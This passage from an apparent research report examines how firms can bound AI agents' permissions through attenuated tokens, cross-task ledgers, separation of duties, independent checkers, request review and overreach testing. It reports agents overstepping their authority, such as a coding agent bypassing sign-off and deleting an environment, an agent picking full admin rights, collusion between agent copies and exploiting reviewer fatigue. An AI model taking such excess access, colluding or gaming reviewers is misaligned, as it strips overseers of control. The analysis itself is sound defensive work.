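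Other drafts concentrate on attenuation. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets a token's holder derive an equal or narrower token offline. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) lets a service verify offline that no agent in a chain has more authority than the one before. Asor intends the design to converge with those of Niyikiza and Coetzee. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) narrows authority with existing OAuth mechanisms and adds no fields to the tokens.

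In early December 2026 none of these was a published standard:

| Proposal | Standing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group draft | The group has reached consensus; due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| Coetzee | Individual draft, experimental | Current version expires on 20 January 2027 |
| OAuth missions, IETF | Individual draft | Version of July 2026 |
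| Niyikiza | Individual draft | Current version expires on 17 December 2026 |
| Asor | Individual draft | Current version expires on 7 March 2027 |
| Kumar | Individual draft | Current version expires on 3 March 2027 |
| Raut | Individual draft | Version of May 2026 reached its expiry date on 23 November 2026 |
| Cruz | Individual draft | Expired in August 2026 |

A firm that wants to build on finished standards today can use OAuth and OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020, which lets an agent request a narrower token from a central server to give to a helper. The server can refuse to issue a wider one, but the firm has to write that rule, decide how to record the purpose, and make sure that the tools check the tokens. A 2025 security scan that Prakash cites examined about 2,000 servers offering tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting the two, and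 found that none required callers to prove their identity.

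## Stopping small permissions from adding up

Attenuation keeps a helper's permissions within its parent's, but it doesn't limit what one agent collects from a series of separate grants. Suppose there are fifteen kinds of permission, as in Noyan's experiment, and each task needs three of them, picked at random. Any one task leaves a given permission out with probability 12/15, or 0.8. If nobody ever removes a permission, the expected number that the agent holds after $k$ tasks is

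$$15\,(1 - 0.8^k).$$

| Tasks completed | Permissions held, no expiry | Pairs of permissions held together, no expiry | Permissions held, with expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 46 | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 83 | 3 |

An approver reviewing these requests one at a time would have had no reason to refuse any of them, because each was for three permissions that the task needed. But some pairs of permissions are risky even though each permission is fairly safe alone, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of permissions. After five tasks, the agent holds about two-thirds of the permissions and 46 of the 105 possible pairs, up from 3 pairs after the first task.

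Real tasks aren't random, so an agent that does much the same job each month will keep asking for the same permissions and accumulate fewer than the formula predicts. The formula better fits an agent that moves between departments.

If every grant expires with its task, the agent never holds more than three permissions at once. But the formula then gives the expected number of permissions the agent has ever held, and the agent may have kept what it gained from each. The cost agent could still have notes on the firm's bills, a credit it negotiated with the cloud provider, and a program that stops servers at night.

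*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running agents. Although the system is carefully designed, retiring an agent leaves a lot behind. Its grants are deleted, so nothing can run as that agent again, but its messages and the programs it wrote stay until a separate clean-up step, and its session log stays even after that. No step can recall a web request that has already left the machine.

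### A ledger that spans tasks

A monitor that compares each action with the current grant will miss all of this. The firm also needs a ledger, a record of grants and what came of them across every task. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, picture such a history as a three-dimensional table that shows who has performed which action on which target. To track accumulation, the ledger also has to cover what remains after a grant ends:

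| What the ledger records | Example for the cost agent |
|---|---|
| Each grant, with its purpose, issuer and dates | Stop idle test servers; infrastructure manager; 1–30 June |
| Each action under the grant | Stopped server 12 |
| Data the agent has read | Bills and usage records for May |
| Things it left running, with a human owner | Night-time shutdown job; site engineer |
| Money and capacity in its name | 40 server-hours |
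| Its helpers and copies | Usage agent, created 3 June |

The last row is easy to forget, but the others are unreliable without it. Brewer and Nash made a similar point about people in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). If a computer kept a separate history for each program a user ran, the user could get around a limit based on past access by opening a different program. An AI agent could do the same by working through a copy. In the system that Eisenach and colleagues describe, a copy starts with the original's transcript up to the moment of copying, including whatever the original had read. The ledger should therefore give the copy the original's history too. A reasonable rule would be to count agents as one if they share a memory or can freely pass data to each other.

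Spending needs a running total as well. Prakash's protocol limits what each helper can spend, but not what all the helpers can spend together. Eisenach and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a helper's budget as a loan from its parent agent. They proved that the agents together can't spend more than the top agent's budget, though the proof covers only one round of loans.

A ledger is also only useful if it is complete. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a ledger silently lost between 10% and 31% of the records when several programs wrote to it at once.

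### Authority that spread in real use

Public records of AI failures suggest that firms already have this problem. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into twelve kinds of failure. They classed 44 as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that a user delegated for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities.

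They drew the cases from two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. To find the ones about agents, they searched for 98 product names, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 incidents. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and dropped 255, because the system wasn't a real agent, it had caused no harm, or the failure didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the remaining incidents, with good agreement, and split the rest. An incident could belong to several kinds.

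The 44 cases are about 6% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of how often authority spreads. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe what became public, and an old credential that nobody removed or misused would never make the news. The search also passed over some records that belonged in the study. There were 23 in a sample of 280, which suggests it missed about 230 in all.

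In 16 of the 44 cases, a person was involved in each step of the agent's work, and the problem was usually access to data. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, went on returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had withdrawn permission by making them private or deleting them, because it still had access to cached copies. The evidence is more doubtful in another case, in which users alleged that Apple's assistant Siri had recorded conversations that nobody had meant it to hear, and Apple paid $95 million to settle without admitting liability.

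In the other 28 cases, the agent took the lead. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

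Nothing in these examples suggests that an agent was trying to gain power. People gave agents access and didn't narrow it, or withdrew it too late. An expiry date wouldn't have stopped Kiro, because the engineer's access was still current. Kiro should have had its own permission, limited to fixing one bug, that didn't count as a person's approval.

### Who proposes and who approves

The sign-off that Kiro bypassed is an example of separation of duties, in which a firm divides an operation into steps and has a different person carry out each one. If one employee creates purchase orders and another approves them, a thief needs an accomplice, which Simon and Zurko say raises the risk of disclosure and capture. Clark and Wilson's 1987 account of commercial computer security makes separation of duties one of two main defences against fraud and error. The other is to let people change important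 data only through approved procedures.

In the simplest version of separation of duty, called static, nobody who may do one step may ever do the other. Nash and Poland objected in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that real offices don't work like this. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help the clerks with a backlog, which is harmless as long as the officer doesn't then verify the same invoices. Dynamic separation allows this by checking what someone has done or is doing, instead of only their role.

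One dynamic rule appears in a proposed standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*. It prevents anyone from using conflicting roles in the same session. Nash and Poland's rule instead prevents anyone from carrying out two steps on the same item. If the firm lets agents handle purchases of cloud capacity, the rules have different effects:

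| Rule | What the cost agent can do |
|---|---|
| Static | Propose purchases, but never approve any |
| Dynamic, by session | Propose a purchase in one session and approve it in the next |
| Dynamic, by item | Approve another agent's purchase, but not its own |

The session rule is too weak for an agent that can end one session and start another in a second. The item rule prevents this and takes little computation. Nash and Poland suggest recording on each item who performed each step, so that the system only has to check whether the same name is already there. But the item rule would let two agents repeatedly approve each other's purchases. Jing quotes an industry analyst's warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

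Static separation is probably the better choice here. Its main disadvantage is that a firm may run short of people, for instance when only one qualified officer is in at lunchtime. But a firm can start another agent whenever it needs one, so it can keep the proposing and approving agents permanently separate.

Grants of permission need the same treatment as purchases. The cost agent may ask for access to the purchasing account, but someone else has to grant it. In Eisenach and colleagues' system, a person issues the first grant, and they proved that an agent can issue grants to its helpers but never to itself.

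An agent can get around this rule if it controls the records that determine what its grant covers, so it mustn't control those either. For example, the cost agent's grant covers idle servers with the tag `test`. If the agent can edit tags, it can put that tag on any idle server and then stop it, without changing its grant. *ContextNest* (2026) applies a suitable rule to the documents that agents rely on. In its stricter mode, nobody, including reviewers, can publish a version they wrote themselves. The server enforces this, so changing the program on the user's side doesn't get around it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) protects the policies themselves by requiring signatures from two people and keeping the files where agents can't write to them.

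### When past access limits future access

Separation of duties divides a single operation among several parties, so it doesn't stop an agent that read confidential bills in June from gaining the right to post on a public forum in July. Brewer and Nash addressed a similar problem in finance, where an analyst who knows one oil company's plans mustn't advise a competitor.

Their rule groups competing companies into conflict classes. A new analyst may open any company's files, but the first choice within a class rules out the others in that class. Someone who has read Oil Company A's files can still read a bank's, but not Oil Company B's. If $H$ is the set of files that the analyst has already opened, $x$ gives a file's conflict class, and $y$ gives its company, the analyst may open a new file $f$ only if

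$$x(h) \ne x(f) \quad \text{or} \quad y(h) = y(f) \qquad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

The firm could apply this rule unchanged to agents negotiating with two rival cloud providers. An agent that had read one provider's confidential quote couldn't open the other's, so it couldn't use one quote to bargain over the other.

With a small change, the rule also works for risky pairs of permissions. The firm could put "read billing records" and "post on the public forum" in one conflict class, so that using either would rule out the other. Unlike Noyan's combination rules, this wouldn't block tasks that need only one of the two permissions.

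The limit has to last longer than the permission that led to it. The cost agent's permission to read bills ends in June, but it may still have its notes in July, so it should still be kept out of the forum then. The firm would have to give the forum to a different agent. Brewer and Nash prove that covering $n$ competing companies requires at least $n$ analysts. This is expensive for a bank, but much less so for a firm that runs agents.

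A second agent won't help if the cost agent can pass it the bills. In Brewer and Nash's example of this problem, an analyst who has read Oil Company A's files could copy them into a bank's file, where a colleague who works with Oil Company B would find them. They therefore restrict writing as well as reading. Under their rule, the firm's cost agent couldn't write billing data anywhere the forum agent can read. They exempt data disguised so well that nobody can tell which company it describes, though they only assume that this is possible.

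Under these rules, an agent loses options as it gains experience. After a year of varied tasks, the cost agent might be allowed to do little beyond reading bills. The firm could then wipe the agent's memory, which it couldn't do with a human analyst, and start again with an agent that has to learn how the firm's systems work.

### Two checkers who make the same mistake

Since a firm can start a second agent so cheaply, it will be tempted to use one as the approver. Suppose two agents check each purchase, and each wrongly approves a bad one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a bad purchase only 1% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their failures have correlation $r$, both fail with probability

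$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$ this is $0.01 + 0.09r$:

| Correlation $r$ | Both checkers approve a bad purchase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Two copies of one model with the same instructions and documents are probably near the bottom of this table. At $r = 1$ the second approval adds nothing, although the log would still show two approvals. Different instructions, or random variation in the model's answers, would lower $r$ somewhat.

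Using a model from another company, the obvious remedy, may do little to stop two models from accepting the same false statements. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true. They measured the models' written answers and also used probes, which are small classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false statements that both accepted was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for different families.

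For two checkers that each fail 10% of the time, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 4.2% when $r$ is 0.36. Lowering $r$ to 0.26 reduces that rate to 3.3%, while halving one checker's error rate instead reduces it to 2.9%. A firm should therefore give a checker's accuracy priority over who made it.

Accurate models may make more similar mistakes, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, but also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the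 usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. (Neither figure is the $r$ in the formula, which concerns whether two checkers fail on the same case.)

Adding more checkers and taking a vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests letting any checker block a purchase instead of counting votes. This would cause more false alarms. If each of two checkers wrongly blocks 10% of good purchases, and $r$ is the correlation between these errors, together they block $0.19 - 0.09r$ of good purchases, or about 16% when $r$ is 0.36.

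Checkers can also fail together when someone misleads them both. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* acknowledges that an agent that falsifies the information it passes on will get a false verdict, however strict the rules are. If the cost agent falsely reports that stopping servers would save only 6%, even two excellent checkers may approve a purchase that the firm doesn't need. An approver should get the usage records from the source and calculate the saving itself.

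A firm can estimate $r$ for its own checkers by planting purchases that it knows to be bad. Suppose it plants 200 and each checker approves 20. If the checkers were independent, about 2 of the bad purchases would get past both. If 9 get past both, $r$ is about 0.39, and the second check catches considerably fewer bad purchases than an independent one would.

### Checkers who cooperate

The formula describes accidents, so it doesn't apply if the approver wants the purchase to go through. Separation of duties deters people partly because a clerk who suggests a fraud to a colleague might be reported to the manager. An agent risks less by approaching a copy of itself, because the copy may well have the same aims. It might not need to approach the copy, since it can guess what the copy will do by considering what it would do itself.

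Some current designs don't address collusion between agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* assumes that agents won't collude, and Jing left collusion out of the tests. That assumption isn't safe now that agents have shown they can coordinate without permission, as supposedly isolated OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

An approving agent may also approve a request it should have questioned, even without colluding. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that models tend to please and to follow instructions, so an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request from a person or another agent. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of orders that someone will carry out without thinking. If each agent in a chain does anything that isn't plainly forbidden, a small misunderstanding in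 the first request can lead to a bad purchase. They want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous.

One precaution is to make sure the approver gains as little as possible from the actions it approves. In the system Eisenach and colleagues describe, one model proposes a risky action and a second model, which has no tools, judges it. The second model can't use the result directly, but it might still favour an agent that shares its aims.

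Firms that handle money can also choose each day which staff may approve payments. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device for authorising payments that recognised up to twelve officers in two teams, Green and Yellow. Each morning a manager activated one or two officers from each team, and every payment required one approval from Green and one from Yellow. Clark and Wilson likewise suggested choosing staff at random, so that a would-be thief couldn't count on working with an accomplice.

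Choosing an officer at random doesn't achieve much if all twelve are copies of one model, because any copy would probably do the same thing. The teams would have to differ in ways that matter, such as having a model on one and a person on the other. For the purchasing account, the firm could also set a fixed limit of $500 a month in the payment system, outside the agents' control. Even if the two agents made the same mistake or helped each other, the firm would lose no more than that each month.

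## Deciding on an agent's requests for more permissions

Some requests for more permissions are legitimate. Software that derives permissions often misses one that a task needs, as Noyan found, and other tasks change along the way. If a firm refuses every request, many tasks will fail. But if it approves requests too easily, its agents can get whatever the original grant left out by asking for it.

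### What a request should contain

The agent should name the permission it lacks, the step that needs it, the narrower options it has tried, and the date when it can give the permission up. Someone other than the agent then decides. If they approve, the permission covers only that step and ends when the step is finished or on the stated date, whichever comes first.

*ToolFence* (2026), a permission system for agents, works much like this. When the system blocks a call that the agent has no permission for, it can record the call and its exact arguments as a pending proposal. The proposal changes nothing until the software that hosts the agent, or an isolated language model, approves it. The agent must then propose the action again so the system can check it against the new permission.

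The second check is useful because circumstances can change after an approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), five models mostly went ahead without valid authority when nothing alerted them to a change, even if their own tools could have revealed it. The paper proposes requiring a valid approval for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. Surapani and colleagues point out that services in such designs still have no widely adopted vocabulary for the purposes people approve, so they can't easily check whether an action fits an approved purpose.

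### Two requests from the cost agent

Suppose the cost agent makes these two requests:

| | Calendar request | Purchasing request |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | Read the test team's calendar | Spend from the purchasing account |
| Step that needs it | Check whether nine idle servers have tests coming up | Buy a year's capacity in advance |
| Narrower options tried | Usage records show only past use; the test team hasn't replied for two days | Stopping idle servers would save only 6% |
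| End date | Friday | End of the month |

The calendar request is justified because checking for planned tests is part of identifying which servers are idle and can be stopped. A wrong guess could shut down a machine that the payroll test needs. The reviewer can confirm that the usage records don't show future tests, then grant access to the calendar entries for those nine servers until Friday.

The purchasing request falls outside the purpose. The reviewer also checks the 6% against the cloud provider's records, finds that stopping the servers would save 11%, and refuses the request. Even if 6% were correct and the firm decided to buy capacity, the finance clerk could buy it, so the agent wouldn't need the account.

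Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic reviewer detected the mismatch and stopped Claude.

### Persuasion and repetition

As the option-counting example showed, an agent that would gain from wider access has a reason to ask for it. It also gains from making its requests persuasive, whether or not they are accurate. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards finishing tasks and approvals help the agent do so, training may also reward whatever wording gets approved.

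The agent can also keep asking. If a reviewer stops a share $q$ of unjustified requests, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1 - q^n$:

| Attempts | Reviewer stops 80% | Reviewer stops 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

In practice, decisions on repeated requests aren't independent. A reviewer who remembers refusing a request will probably refuse it again, which keeps the agent's overall chance of approval closer to its chance on a single attempt. But an agent that learns why it was refused can raise that chance by writing a better request or trying a reviewer who hasn't seen the last one.

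Limiting retries gives only partial protection. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, returns to manual approval after its automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the firm stopped taking requests after three refusals in a row, an agent with an 80% chance of refusal on each request would still get one approved 49% of the time. It would be safer to let a refusal stand until the evidence changes. The firm's ledger should record each refusal with its reason, and every later reviewer should see it, including those who handle requests from the agent's helpers and copies.

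The record should also state how much the refusal rules out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the reviewer refuses only access to the purchasing account, the cost agent might next ask to charge the capacity to another department. Refusing "any advance purchase under this grant" would cover both requests.

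### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who has only the agent's account is partly judging how well the agent writes. Anthropic therefore shows its automatic reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, including those explanations and outputs made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Without them, the reviewer still missed 17% of 52 such actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent.

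A declared purpose clarifies what the user consented to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic reviewers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. On 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions, the reviewers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tools' output stated the rule that the action broke.

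Yang and colleagues then added a statement of whose files, which project and which part of the system the agent could change. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, they approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat without the statement. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Using a stronger model instead didn't reliably help. The statements also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so a purpose written by a busy manager would probably help less.

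Even with a clear statement, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as medium risk and poorly authorised, usually because they seemed small or reversible. Size and reversibility are the wrong tests for purpose binding, because a small permission can still fall outside the purpose, and small permissions add up.

Human reviewers also need more than a description of the next step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from invoice details that the user had said not to send. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

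| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is uncertain whether arranging those facts helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, reviewers stopped only about 76% of unsafe requests, so the 80% used in the earlier calculation may be too high.

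### Whether agents ask at all

An agent that doesn't recognise that it needs permission won't ask for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well models judge this. Each of its 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the agent proposes either moving a thumbnail image to the trash or deleting it permanently. Ten models judged every scenario five times, giving 7,800 answers. Three computer science students supplied the human answers.

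The models agreed with the students' majority answer 51% to 73% of the time. Pochampally's simple keyword rule agreed 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. The rule changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so a high score doesn't show that a model responds to what matters. The scores are also hard to interpret because the students agreed with one another only moderately. The models did respond strongly to scope, choosing to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user's instruction no longer asked for the action.

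The way a question was presented strongly affected some models' decisions. Pochampally asked the same questions in five equivalent formats, such as a shorter menu or an open question. The share of cases in which a model chose to act changed by at most 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

Every model also asked less often when it had to do the task with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tool runs with a question. The tool version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so it's unclear which change caused the drop. In separate tests with explicit written rules, three models decided correctly at least 97% of the time.

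The firm should write down when the agent must ask for permission. If the agent tries a blocked action without asking, the monitor should turn the attempt into a request. Asking seems to go with better behaviour. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a test in which agents that consulted the user first overreached less often.

### Rules written in advance

A firm could avoid many requests by setting rules in advance, such as "never buy capacity". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge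 pass.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the ten actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
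|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Decided on flagged actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Wrote rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the flagged-action group, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

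Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, they had approved 133. They approved 67% of the overreach requests that reached them, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Yan's study can't explain this difference. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected and therefore less careful.

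The study was short, and no real money or data was at stake. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them.

A firm with a well-written purpose can be more decisive. If the agent's purpose is to stop idle servers, it never needs the purchasing account, so the firm can choose "never". In Yan's study, every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without hindering the user's tasks. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent makes a specific and perhaps persuasive request.

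### Permissions with a price

Reviewers would also get fewer requests if agents chose plans that needed less access. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose showing the cost of each permission to an agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions and can lease more within an "envelope" that its owner sets. A "ceiling" forbids dangerous combinations, whatever cost the agent would accept.

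Each lease uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The cost per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g w_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the power of the permission $g$, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier $s$ rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, and $h_g$ rises with the number of recent requests, including refused ones. The budget refills over time, and the agent loses all its leases if it runs out. Helpers share their parent's budget, so the agent can't get more by creating them.

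In a worked example, an agent has to fix software that fails to build. If it starts with read access, requests write access only when it has found the fault, and gives up both permissions when it finishes, it uses 93 units of its budget. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. In another example, planted text makes the agent request access to one private project after another. It gets access to eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and the owner then receives one question about 22 projects instead of 22 separate questions. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing what it has read.

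These numbers come from an illustrative simulation, and nobody has yet tested whether models respond to such prices. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a planner has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the issuer of permissions enforces the limits even if the planner ignores prices.

The scheme handles repeated requests well, and splitting a large request into small ones doesn't reduce the total counted against the agent. But the scheme counts how long an agent holds a permission, and an agent with administrator rights could create a permanent account in under a minute. Parkinson and colleagues recommend putting permissions that could allow irreversible harm under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

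Permissions that use little of the budget can also last indefinitely. With the example's numbers, an agent could keep renewing its access to read one public project, because this uses less than 2 units a minute and the budget refills at 5. If an agent leases the same permission in task after task, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. This saves time when the need is real, but it also gives an agent a way to make a temporary permission permanent by leasing it often.

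### Tired reviewers and failed tasks

When every request goes to a person, people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

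Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. The 89% figure also applies to obvious dangers. On the vague requests that Yang and colleagues used, Claude Code's reviewer missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and automatic review they can't inspect or control.

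Under some assumptions, asking less often is safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable. When the reviewer saw 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. This result depends on assumed fatigue, not measurements of real people, though the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. An agent could also exploit such fatigue by hiding an important request among trivial ones.

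At the firm where about 230 of the 1,000 daily tasks lack a permission, one reviewer would spend over two hours a day on requests. This assumes 33 seconds per request, the median for the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested. Most requests would come after the fiftieth, by which point Anthropic's testers were catching very little. Refusing every request would save the time but could leave those tasks unfinished.

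The firm can instead sort requests by what a wrong approval would cost. If 95% of requests for a permission are justified and a failed task costs $100, approving them all automatically is worthwhile as long as each wrong approval costs less than $1,900. Permission to read a few calendar entries probably meets that test. Access to the purchasing account, administrator rights and the right to create accounts don't, because an agent could use them to gain power that outlasts the task. For those permissions, the firm should prefer a failed task to a doubtful approval. Someone will probably notice the failure and can then correct the agent's permissions, whereas unneeded administrator rights could go unnoticed for a year.

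If automatic checks settled 180 of the 230 requests, the other 50 would take about 28 minutes to review, and two or three people could share the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and recommends rotating the people who oversee them. The firm could also slip a few unjustified requests into the queue each week and use the share that reviewers catch to decide which requests reviewers can safely handle.

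## Testing whether agents take more authority than their task needs

A reference monitor can keep an agent within its grant, but the agent still decides how much of the grant to use. If the grant is too broad, as some in Noyan's experiment were, only the agent's restraint keeps it from using the excess. The firm can test that restraint before handing over real permissions by giving the agent a job that needs little authority, making more available, and recording what the agent takes.

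In tests published in 2026, agents often took more authority than their task needed. They mostly did so to finish the task, and there is much less evidence of agents gathering power to use later.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose the firm builds a copy of its cloud systems with invented data, asks the cost agent to cut the bill by 10%, and leaves administrator rights available for the agent to take.

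The agent must be able to reach 10% without those rights. If stopping idle servers saved only 6%, the test would instead measure whether the agent is willing to fail. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) had two language models check that every low-privilege tool in their tests could do the job alone. Human reviewers then discarded the doubtful cases.

The administrator rights in the test must also work, because if an access control blocked them, the test wouldn't show how the agent would have used them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the forbidden actions technically possible. It also lets the agent continue after it has finished the task, because it may overreach at that point.

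The test should include the pressures of ordinary work, such as a vague instruction, a slow official procedure or a tool that fails once. An agent with no reason to take a shortcut may look more careful than it is. But heavy hints or dramatic threats can lead the agent to treat the test as a role-play. The agent should also be able to ask its user questions, as it could in real use.

Finally, the firm needs a record of what the agent did and what it still holds afterwards, because users' impressions aren't enough. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures in work they had delegated to agents. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting separately on each thing that persists, because lasting permissions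 carry a different risk from lasting memory. Few researchers have looked at permissions this way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory and other state, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority at all.

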